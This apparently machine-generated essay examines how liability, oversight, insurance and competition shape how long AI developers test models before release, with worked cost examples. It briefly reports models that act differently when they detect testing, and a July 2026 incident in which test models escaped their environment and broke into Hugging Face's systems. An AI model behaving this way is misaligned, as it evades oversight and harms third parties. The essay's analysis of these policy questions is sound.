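# Do liability, oversight and labour protections change how far AI developers trade safety for speed?

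## The choice between testing longer and releasing sooner

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test each new one before they release it. Testers look for dangerous abilities, try to get around the safeguards against misuse and check whether the model stays within its instructions. Longer testing usually finds more faults, but every extra week costs money and gives competitors a chance to release first. This choice between reducing risk and releasing sooner is the safety-speed trade-off. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers face it too. Societies try to influence it through courts that make companies pay for accidents, government inspection, and laws that protect employees who object. It is uncertain how far these measures change the behaviour of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

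Testing times vary widely. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave safety evaluators six months with GPT-4 in 2023. By 2025 it was giving them days with newer models, according to a Financial Times investigation that City AM summarised in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some outside testers also told Axios that they had days where they had once had weeks, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Anthropic held back the first version of its Claude model for roughly six months, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought the wait had "real commercial consequences". In November 2026 the company delayed early training of its next model by six weeks to make staffing and technical changes, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Most of these figures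 come from the companies themselves or from unnamed testers, and they are too few to establish a trend.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by over 100 experts, describes the problem as a market failure in which developers do not bear all the harm their products cause. Many AI harms fall on third parties, and a company has less reason to pay for prevention when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. The law is an uncertain remedy, since responsibility for a harmful output may lie with the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it or the user. Much of this is reasoning from incentives, so Bengio and colleagues write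 that companies "may" face such trade-offs.

### Who makes the decision

The engineer who finds a fault knows the most about it, but may risk their job or a promotion by delaying a launch. The engineer's manager is responsible for meeting the release date. The firm weighs lost sales against possible lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A government considers harm to the public, but may also want its own industry to stay ahead of other countries'. RAND, an American research organisation, models a state's choice about artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) as a trade-off between the benefit of being first and the perceived risks of speeding up.

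In September 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns raised by its own researchers, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI made the decision itself after this internal warning, and Anthropic's six-week delay followed the same pattern. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, so Anthropic both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. Risk acceptance is the probability and size of harm that a person, firm or state will tolerate for a given gain in speed or cost. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking developers' risk acceptance before a release.

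### What each kind of rule changes

An externality is harm to people other than the one whose decision caused it. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, shifts some of that loss to the developer.

Liability comes in two main forms (Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*). Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Courts mostly apply negligence and keep strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Strict liability is easier to apply because a court needs to observe only the harm, whereas to apply negligence well it must also work out how much care the defendant should have taken. Negligence is also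 harder to apply to some decisions than others. A court can examine whether a developer tested a model properly, but it will find it hard to judge whether the developer should have been doing that research at all. Shavell names research and development as an activity that is hard to cover under the negligence standard.

Oversight means inspection, audit, testing or approval by someone outside the team that builds the product, usually before harm occurs. An overseer can require a minimum amount of testing or refuse a release, whether or not the developer could afford to pay for an accident. Much outside testing of AI models falls short of this because the testers rely on access that companies grant voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that this means testers have to stay on good terms with the companies.

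Labour protections are rules that shield employees from dismissal or retaliation, or give them a collective voice at work. They reduce the risk to an engineer who reports a fault or refuses to approve a release, but they don't change how much an accident costs the firm.

### A model of testing time

Shavell's analysis starts from a party that spends an amount on care and faces an accident whose probability falls as it spends more. The same idea works with weeks of testing. Suppose a developer picks a testing time t, in weeks, to make this sum as small as possible:

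c·t + s·p(t)·H

Here c is the cost of one week's delay, p(t) is the probability of an accident after t weeks of testing, H is the harm an accident would do, and s is the share of that harm the developer expects to pay. This share can be below 1 for several reasons, including the chance that nobody sues and the chance that the developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay full damages (Shavell 1984, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*).

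In an illustrative case, an accident would do $1 billion of harm, each week of delay costs $5 million, and the probability of an accident starts at 10% and falls with weeks of testing according to p(t) = 0.10·e^(-0.25t). The first week of testing reduces expected harm by about $22 million, and the seventh by slightly less than $5 million. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm therefore stops during the seventh week. More generally, if a developer expects to pay for a share s of the harm and each week of delay costs c million dollars, it minimises its total expected cost by testing for t = 4·ln(25s/c) weeks, or not at all if 25s is less than c.

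| Share of harm paid (s) | Weekly cost of delay (c) | Testing time | Remaining accident probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | 6.4 weeks | 2% | $20 million |
| 0.5 | $5 million | 3.7 weeks | 4% | $40 million |
| 0.2 | $5 million | none | 10% | $100 million |
| 1 | $10 million | 3.7 weeks | 4% | $40 million |

At s = 0.2 the first week of testing still prevents $22 million of expected harm, but it saves the developer only about $4.4 million, which is less than the week costs.

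Only the ratio of s to c appears in the formula, so doubling the cost of delay shortens testing exactly as much as halving the share of harm the developer pays. A legislature could double developers' expected liability and see no change in testing if competition had doubled the cost of delay over the same period. A study of liability therefore has to cover competition too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the same two forces in a model of AI labs racing one another and finds that neither alone explains their speed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI release, also finds that the best pre-release window shrinks as delay grows more expensive. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that rivals can also give a firm a reason to wait, since it may hold back to learn from a competitor's experience.

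The table assumes strict liability, and a negligence rule can give different results. Suppose courts treat 6.4 weeks of testing as reasonable care. A developer that expects to pay half the harm can comply for $32 million and owe no damages, or it can test for 3.7 weeks and face $18 million in delay plus $20 million in expected damages. Complying is cheaper, so it tests for the full period. At s = 0.2, skipping the tests is cheaper, at $20 million in expected damages. A negligence rule can therefore still lead to full testing when a developer expects to pay only part of the harm, provided that the court knows how much testing is right.

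Testing for 6.4 weeks may not be best for society either. If much of the $5 million is business lost to a rival, society loses less from delay than the developer does, and even full liability leaves testing too short. If delay keeps a useful product from people who would gain more from it than they pay, 6.4 weeks may be too long. Much of the disagreement about AI regulation is over which of these effects is larger.

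The formula fits AI badly in two ways. First, nobody knows the curve p(t). Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release often fail to predict what a model does in use, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. An extra week of testing may therefore improve safety less than the formula assumes. Second, harm can occur before release. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Preventing accidents of that kind depends on the time spent securing the test environment before the test begins.

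### Preferences, incentives and authority

Testing can get longer for three reasons that people often confuse. The first is a change in risk preferences. If an executive comes to dread a $1 billion loss as though it were $2 billion, then in the example above, with full liability, that executive would test for 9.2 weeks instead of 6.4. The second is a change in incentives. A court ruling that raises s from 0.5 to 1 lengthens testing from 3.7 weeks to 6.4, even though everyone's attitude to risk stays the same. The third is a change in who chooses t. A board may hand the release decision to a safety committee whose pay does not depend on the launch date, while the firm's costs and its executives' attitudes stay the same.

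A firm may test for longer because the law gives it an incentive to or because its leaders have become more cautious, and an observer who sees only the longer testing cannot tell which. If the law lapses, a firm that responded to the incentive can be expected to go back to shorter tests, whereas a firm with more cautious leaders might not. Authority to delay a release matters most where the people who know about a fault are not the ones who gain from an early release, as is often the case in a large company.

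*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players' taste for risk, measured separately, did not significantly predict who chose unsafe development. Players were more likely to choose it if their opponent had done so in the previous round, and those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns come from exploratory analysis done after the preregistered hypotheses failed, so they need to be replicated.

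The failure of one of those hypotheses challenges the view that a race will slow if the competitors expect to lose more from accidents. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. But the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, and the game had no injured third parties, courts or employers. It is therefore more relevant to rivalry and risk preferences than to liability.

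### When safety pays for itself

Sometimes there is little to trade off, because the safer product also sells better. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows when this is true, using the example of restaurants and food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, a careless one loses customers, so owners take proper care even without liability. If diners know only the average risk across all restaurants, a careful owner cannot charge more for being careful, and standards stay low. Where the victims are strangers to the business, customers have no self-interested reason to pay for the victims' safety.

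Customers are more likely to pay for some kinds of AI safety than others. A company that rents a coding assistant will notice if it deletes files, and will pay for one that does not. It has little ability or reason to check whether the model would help somebody else design a weapon. In the testing-time model, extra sales from a more reliable product reduce c. If those sales cover the whole cost of delay, the developer keeps testing however small its liability.

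Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the market rewards more than plain reliability. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that rivals grew interested in the practice once they heard why they had lost candidates. Customers, he says, sometimes have a similar effect. He has an obvious interest in this account, but he also says that the commercial race to the bottom is real and that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead. The company's share prospectus, as quoted in Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an older and blunter view from Ford, whose president liked to say that "Safety doesn't sell" at the time when the company, under pressure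 from imported cars in the 1960s, planned to design and build a new model in 25 months.

A disaster would also hurt the whole industry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one expert expected developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident, for fear of a public and regulatory backlash. That fear gives each firm some reason to be careful, but a weaker one than it might appear, because a firm that caused a disaster would share the backlash with its competitors.

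### Three positions

Supporters of liability argue that developers who must pay for the harm they cause will test for about as long as the testing is worth, without a regulator having to work out how long that is. Supporters of common rules argue that a developer that slows down alone mostly loses its market to faster rivals, so only limits that bind every firm will lengthen testing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a formal version of this argument, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. Sceptics of both approaches expect lawsuits and approval procedures to do more harm, through expense and delayed products, than the accidents they prevent would.

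Much of this disagreement is about facts. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factual questions that bear on the choice between liability and regulation in any industry: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. At least two more matter for AI. One is how much of a developer's loss from delay is due to rivals, because a rule that applies to every developer can remove only that part. The other is whether what engineers know about a model reaches the person who sets the release date.

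## The case for making developers pay for harm

Supporters of liability argue that a developer knows better than any court or regulator what its model can do, what another week of testing would cost and which tests are worth running. If it has to pay for all the harm the model causes, it has a reason to use that knowledge when it decides how long to test. This is the deterrence theory of accident law, which Steven Shavell did much to develop in its modern form. Under this theory, the main purpose of damages is to prevent accidents, and compensating victims is secondary.

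The theory holds exactly only under idealised conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists them: companies are rational, uninsured and fully informed, markets have no other failures, and courts work as the law intends. Most objections to liability for AI are claims that one of these conditions fails badly, and most replies are proposals for fixing that failure.

### Why strict liability covers more than negligence

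Economists distinguish the care a company takes in a risky activity from how much of that activity it does. For a driver, care is how cautiously they drive each mile, and activity is how many miles they drive. For an AI developer, care includes testing a model and securing the computers it runs on. Activity includes how many models the developer trains, how far each one goes beyond the last and how soon it starts the next.

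A court deciding a negligence claim looks mainly at how much care the developer took. In the testing-time example, if courts again treat 6.4 weeks of testing as reasonable, complying costs the developer $32 million and leaves $20 million of expected harm, for which it will owe nothing. The developer therefore gains from releasing any model worth more than $32 million to it after development costs. If the model is worth $40 million, the developer gains $8 million, but the developer and its potential victims together are $12 million worse off. Releasing ten such models a year would do ten times the damage, even though each would meet the court's standard of care.

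Under strict liability the same developer still tests for 6.4 weeks, but it also expects to pay the remaining $20 million. It therefore releases only models worth more than $52 million to it, and does not release the $40 million model. The court does not have to decide whether the model should exist. To get the same result under negligence, the court would have to estimate the model's value and compare it with the risk left after testing.

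The same reasoning applies to pace, because a developer can run every test that courts expect and still add risk by starting a new model before its researchers understand the previous one. A court might find no carelessness in the developer's records, but under strict liability the developer would still pay if its haste caused harm. Strict liability can also discourage too much development, because the developer weighs the harm against its own revenue, which may be far less than the model is worth to its users.

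### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous. These activities carry a serious risk of harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Debris from blasting, for example, may land in the wrong place however well the crew prepares. Crop dusting and keeping wild animals also count.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that frontier AI development belongs in the same category. He uses the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, as his example. If an employee had broken into another company's servers for a work exercise, OpenAI would be liable automatically, because employers answer for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. The law does not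 treat a model as an employee, so the victim would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were careless. Weil thinks this could be difficult, because OpenAI's decision to weaken the models' safeguards for the test may have been reasonable given what it knew and could learn. In his view, the category exists for risk that remains despite reasonable precautions.

If the law treated models as employees, developers would probably still escape liability in some of the most serious cases. A nightclub is liable when its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not when he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. By the same logic, Weil writes, a developer could be liable for a model that used unlawful means to complete its assigned task, but probably not for one that pursued an unintended goal it had acquired in training. Models with goals of their own are among the main worries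 of AI safety researchers.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, also favours strict liability, partly because judges and juries would no longer have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what careful development looks like. But he accepts that courts might not agree that advanced AI is ultrahazardous. They have traditionally looked for a risk of physical injury or property damage, and the breach he discusses involved stolen data. They also usually ask whether the activity is common, which is one reason driving doesn't count as ultrahazardous. Many people use AI models but only a few companies train the most capable ones, so the answer may depend on whether the court thinks it is judging the use of AI or its training.

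A single accident also does not show that reasonable care would have failed to prevent it. If better isolation of the test environment would have stopped the breach cheaply, ordinary negligence law may be enough. Weil answers that developers cannot yet verify whether a model is aligned, meaning whether it will pursue the goals they intended. On that reasoning, whether AI belongs in the category depends on the current state of safety engineering, and better engineering could remove it.

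Legislatures can settle the question without waiting for a court. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that cover conduct by an AI system that would be a legal wrong if a person did it. The developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was careless about it. The European Union has already passed a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats AI systems as products and applies strict liability to those released from 9 December 2026 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A claimant does not have to prove that the producer was careless, but must still show that the product was defective. This may bring back some of the difficulty of proving carelessness, because people disagree about how safe a general-purpose model ought to be.

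### Proof, scattered victims and slow courts

A victim will find it hard to prove that a developer was careless, because most of the evidence is in the developer's files and the industry has few settled practices to compare it with. Courts have dealt with similar gaps before. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals tested as little as it did. The paper adds that courts could use voluntary guidance, such as the AI risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, as evidence of reasonable practice.

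The comparison was easy in the tug case because radios and cargo both had prices. The equivalent figures for AI safety are mostly guesses, so supporters of strict liability prefer to drop the question of fault. A victim would still have to prove causation by showing whose model did the harm. After the July breach, Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events without identifying the model behind them. OpenAI came forward, but a less open developer would have been hard to sue.

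Causation is even harder to prove when a criminal misuses a model. Kierans and colleagues suggest borrowing from nuclear law, which holds an operator liable for harm that outsiders cause if it failed to secure its plant. A developer that failed to secure its model would likewise be liable, although a court would again have to decide how much security was enough.

Harm can also be spread across so many people that few of them sue. If a model's mistakes cost ten million people $100 each, the total is $1 billion, but few would go to court over $100. The usual remedy is a class action, in which many victims sue together. Another is to multiply the damages, so that if only one victim in five wins compensation, each award is five times the loss. Both remedies work only if victims can trace their losses to a particular product. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023)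 lists political polarisation and weakened democracy among the possible costs of AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove their share of those costs.

Delays in paying damages also weaken the incentive to test. Suppose the developer would have to pay damages five years after release, and it discounts future money at 10% a year. A $1 billion award is then worth $621 million to it at release, so it tests for 4.5 weeks instead of 6.4. Courts can correct for this by adding interest to the award, but that does not help if the firm has closed by then, and it may have little effect on executives who expect to have left. Insurance could do more, because the developer pays the premium before any accident, while it is still deciding how long to test.

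### Disasters larger than the firm

Suppose the developer in the example has $500 million of assets. It can lose no more than that, however much a court awards, so it expects to pay half of a $1 billion harm, and s = 0.5. Under strict liability it therefore stops testing after 3.7 weeks instead of 6.4. Stopping earlier saves the developer about $14 million in delay costs but adds $20 million of expected harm, so society is about $6 million worse off with each release.

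The gap widens with the size of the disaster. If an accident would do $10 billion of harm, 15.6 weeks of testing would be worthwhile. The developer with $500 million still stops at 3.7 weeks, because the most it can lose is still $500 million. Larger companies could pay for a $1 billion accident, so they face this problem only at higher levels of harm, as in Weil's example of an escaped model that targets critical infrastructure.

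A negligence rule can work better when a developer has limited assets, because the same developer would still test for the full 6.4 weeks to avoid owing anything. Supporters of strict liability therefore need a way to raise the amount the developer expects to pay.

Weil suggests using near misses, in which conduct that risked an uninsurable disaster causes a small, payable harm instead. He thinks courts should consider adding punitive damages in these cases, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in proportion to the disaster risked. Suppose failures of one kind cause 20 minor incidents for every $1 billion disaster, which would leave $500 million unpaid. If the court adds $25 million to the award in each minor incident, the developer pays an extra $500 million across the 20 incidents, and s rises to 1.

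The calculation depends on the ratio of near misses to disasters, which nobody knows for a disaster that has never happened. A court that guessed 200 to 1 when the true ratio was 20 to 1 would add only $2.5 million each time and raise s from 0.5 to 0.55. Minor incidents must also have the same causes as disasters, or developers will spend their effort preventing the wrong thing. Heavy awards would give developers a reason to conceal near misses. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so applying them to a developer that had taken reasonable care would require changing the law.

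### When insurance reduces risk

Weil would also require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, so that victims could collect more than the developer owns. He would apply the requirement once a developer starts using a model internally, and perhaps earlier, because a model can do harm before its release.

Insurance makes payment more certain, but it can also make accidents more likely, a problem economists call moral hazard. If a policy covers the whole $1 billion for a fixed premium, the developer pays the same whether or not it tests, so liability gives it no reason to test. An insurer can restore that reason if it can observe the testing and set the premium accordingly. In the example, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $100 million with no testing, $40 million after 3.7 weeks and $20 million after 6.4 weeks. A developer facing those premiums would test for 6.4 weeks,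 the same as if it could pay for the whole disaster itself.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, studied when insurers prevent more harm than they cause by making clients less careful (moral hazard). Insurers reduce harm by charging riskier clients more, leaving part of each loss with the client, inspecting safety practices and refusing cover. Some have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter rules. Others have underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged clients to avoid liability through superficial compliance and hiding information. Trout concludes that insurance is most useful for catastrophes that harm people other than the product's buyers, because market pressure gives companies little reason to prevent them and people judge such risks badly.

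Trout's preferred law would require insurance only for catastrophic risks. It would encourage the major developers to use a single specialised insurer, ideally one owned by its policyholders (a mutual). With no competitor, that insurer would have less reason to underprice risk, and each developer would gain from the others' safety because it would share their losses. The law would also ban pure captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company and so leave the risk with that company. Trout does not expect such an arrangement to form without legislation. The market seems to be moving the other way, since major insurers have tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) mention in the latest version of their paper.

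Weil accepts that some risks are too large to insure, or would produce too many claims at once for insurers to cover. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for a nuclear accident at the largest amount of insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to adopt strict safety standards, with a federal body certifying those that comply. But the harm could exceed the cap, and liability would give developers no reason to prevent the excess.

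### Combining liability with compulsory testing

Another approach is to accept that liability has a limit and make testing compulsory. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) modelled a developer that decides how novel to make an algorithm, whether to try it on a small group of users first, and whether to keep it on the market once its effects are known. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm to others is more uncertain. The developer suffers from that harm as any other household does, but ignores the harm to everyone else.

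Let u be the algorithm's value, h the harm to one household and N the number of households. An unregulated developer keeps the algorithm on the market as long as h is at most u. A planner who counted everyone's harm would keep it only if h were at most u/(N + 1). With 99 households, the developer tolerates 100 times as much harm as the planner would. Nobody knows h before release, so the developer and the planner each apply their own limit to the expected harm. When expected harm lies between the two limits, the developer releases the algorithm at once, whereas the planner would test it first.

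Full liability removes the difference, because the developer pays for the harm to all N households and still suffers its own share. The developer therefore chooses the right novelty, tests when it should and withdraws algorithms that do more harm than good. Guerreiro and colleagues then cap the damages at the developer's revenue. Once a test has revealed the harm, the cap doesn't distort the decision to withdraw. If the harm is large enough to reach the cap, damages take all the revenue and the developer still suffers its own share, so it withdraws the algorithm.

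Before testing, the developer decides whether to release an algorithm by averaging over everything that might happen. Because its liability is capped, it counts each catastrophe as costing no more than its revenue, so an early release looks better than it is. It therefore skips some tests that society would want and makes its algorithms too novel. Compulsory testing prevents the developer from releasing early. Liability then leads it to withdraw a harmful algorithm without being ordered to, and to choose the right level of novelty. The policy delays algorithms that were safe enough to release at once, but the loss is small if the test is short compared with the product's life. Official approval without liability does worse, because developers still make their algorithms too novel.

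This result assumes that the test reveals the harm completely. In their September 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues allowed some uncertainty to remain after testing. The cap then also distorts the final release decision, because the developer still counts the loss from a possible catastrophe as no more than its revenue. The revised assumption is closer to the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues described.

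The revision also allows for disagreement between developers and society about the risk, and it recommends testing followed by official approval instead of testing with liability. It describes this policy as second-best because developers may still choose designs that are too risky. A regulator could not credibly deter them by threatening to reject every design that is too novel, because once a developer has built a useful algorithm, approving it does more good than banning it.

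In the May 2026 version, optimism alone is enough to make liability ineffective. A developer that thinks accidents are half as likely as they really are behaves like one that expects to pay half the damages. In the testing-time example, it would test for 3.7 weeks, even if it could pay the full $1 billion. A regulator could in principle charge optimistic developers more, but it cannot observe what developers believe, and optimists would gain by pretending to be pessimists. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial and, after a trial, use the results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a sign that developers sometimes run such trials voluntarily.

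They prove that this policy achieves the best outcome in their model, but two of the model's assumptions favour it. First, the developer has already designed its algorithm, so excessive novelty does not arise. Second, they measure outcomes using the regulator's beliefs about the risk. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy will hold back useful products. Between 2023 and 2026, the research shifted from supporting liability backed by testing to supporting a regulator that can refuse a release.

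### Who along the supply chain should pay

A frontier developer often sells access to its model to other companies, which build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add their own safety training, and they compete for customers. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents.

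In Tsoy's model, dividing an existing liability differently between a provider and its customer changes only the provider's fee. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot makes mistakes that cost the agency $10 per thousand conversations, and a new law moves $6 of that cost to the provider. The provider raises its fee by $6, so the agency's total cost and the provider's profit stay the same, and neither has a new reason to invest in safety.

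Liability that adds a cost nobody in the chain was paying before can raise or lower safety investment. If training can prevent most accidents, having to pay for them makes training more worthwhile. If many accidents would happen anyway, the liability acts mainly as a tax, which reduces sales and leaves each company with less to gain from safety. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. It also assumes that firms know how much the provider has invested before they agree a fee, and that the bargain also covers each firm's own safety spending.

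*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) reaches a different result by assuming that the user cannot see how much the developer has spent on accuracy. The user is a professional, such as a doctor who asks an AI system whether to operate and can pay to check its advice before acting. If the doctor is liable, she has the right incentives to check the advice and choose the treatment, but the developer has no reason to spend money on accuracy because she cannot see that spending. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor has too little incentive to check.

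De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the user should pay only where checking is essential and liability would make the user do it. When the technology is accurate enough to use without checking, the developer should pay, so the best rule may change as models improve. Even if the developer is liable, a doctor may avoid the AI because she expects to check its output too little and a bad outcome would still hurt her reputation. Making the developer pay only if the doctor checked would leave fewer cases for user liability, but courts would need evidence that she did.

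So whether it matters who pays depends largely on whether buyers can judge a model's safety. A large company can test a chatbot for common mistakes and refuse to pay for a bad one, much as Tsoy assumes. It is less likely to detect a rare and dangerous ability, so holding the developer liable can do more to improve safety in that case. Developers sometimes accept liability voluntarily. Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material that its AI software generated, and De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a company to preventing the harm.

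An American jury may have to divide the fault. In an online experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues studied how 199 Americans would do this. Each participant read two of four stories, which included a voice-cloning scam and an AI system that deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

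One participant assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then divided the AI's share among the other three, bringing them to 12%, 47% and 41%. On a $1 million loss, the deployer would owe $470,000 under the new division, compared with $550,000 if it had taken on the AI's whole share. In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user. Some of this shift was only rescaling, with every remaining share growing in proportion. By a stricter measure that allows for this, blame shifted to the victim or user in 27% of cases. In two of the four stories, however, the deployer had no causal role, so blaming the user there may have been fair.

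These shifts lower the share of harm that a deployer expects to pay for, and they hurt victims most when the user has no money. If each defendant pays only for its own share, the victim in the example could fail to collect the user's $410,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the full $880,000 from the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that rule when both the deployer and the user of generative AI were careless.

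Jurors who knew about the rule might invent fault in order to reach a rich defendant. When the researchers told some participants about this rule or others with similar all-or-nothing thresholds, only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. The estimated overall shift in the victim's favour was about 4 percentage points. Participants worked alone, without deliberating as a real jury would. How jurors assign fault would also matter under the Rhode Island and New York bills, which make the developer liable without fault only if the user and any intermediary were blameless. A juror who moved the AI's share of the blame to the user could prevent the developer from being held liable on that basis.

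## The case that competition requires rules binding every firm

Supporters of common rules doubt that making developers pay for harm will slow them much while they face fast-moving rivals. In the testing-time model, developers lose some business to competitors with each week's delay, and liability doesn't reduce that loss. If one country doubles the damages its developers would owe, they may test for longer and lose customers to foreign firms that have no new reason to be careful. Even under a liability law that covers every developer, each one decides alone how long to test, knowing that the others may release first. The pressure is greatest when being first brings a large extra reward. In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic,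 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

### How more rivals make a race riskier

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. One explanation is that a firm's safety work matters most if that firm wins. A firm with no rivals is sure to use its own safety work, whereas one of ten equal firms has only a 10% chance of doing so.

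Firms may race to launch AGI even when they expect to lose money on it. In an illustrative case, two firms are racing, and the winner gains $100 billion if its AGI is safe. Launching costs $20 billion and carries a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each firm $400 billion. The firm that launches expects to lose $70 billion, so both would be better off if neither did. But a firm that lets its rival launch expects to lose $120 billion, so each does $50 billion better by launching first.

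Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when the number of firms passes a critical point, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it, but firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had left the market, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

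When every firm gets more money or computing power, AGI always arrives sooner in the model, but the effect on safety depends on the critical size. In a market smaller than that, the extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, while in a larger market they make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power, a common proposal for slowing all developers at once, could therefore make AGI less safe if the market is small enough. Nobody has measured the critical size for real AI companies, so a government cannot use the model to determine which case it faces.

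In this model, if a firm can convince its rivals that it will move slowly and spend more on safety, they slow down too. Heavy liability on a leading developer might make such a promise more believable, which weakens the claim that a penalty on one firm must fail. But a firm that can quietly change its release date will find it hard to convince its rivals.

### Liability for a catastrophe that hits everyone

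In the example, a firm faces the same expected $120 billion loss from a catastrophe whether it launches first or second, so the loss cancels out when the firm compares the two. If the harm to each firm doubled to $800 billion, launching first would still be $50 billion better. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory of AGI races on this cancellation. In that theory, fear of a shared disaster does not slow the race, however large the disaster, unless some of the loss falls only on the firm that launches.

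Liability could supply that cost, but after the worst disasters there might be no court to award damages and nobody to collect them. Tan therefore proposes that a developer place a deposit with an independent custodian before it deploys AGI. A developer that deployed without a safety certificate would forfeit the deposit, even if no accident followed. In Tan's equations, however, the developer loses the deposit only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. This difference changes how large the deposit must be, as the table shows for the two firms in the example.

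| Change to the example | Advantage of launching first |
|---|---|
| None | $50 billion |
| Catastrophe costs each firm $800 billion | $50 billion |
| Launching firm loses $100 billion if its AGI is unsafe | $20 billion |
| Launching firm loses $167 billion if its AGI is unsafe | none |
| Launching firm loses $50 billion for any uncertified launch | none |
| Second firm receives 36% of the prize | none |

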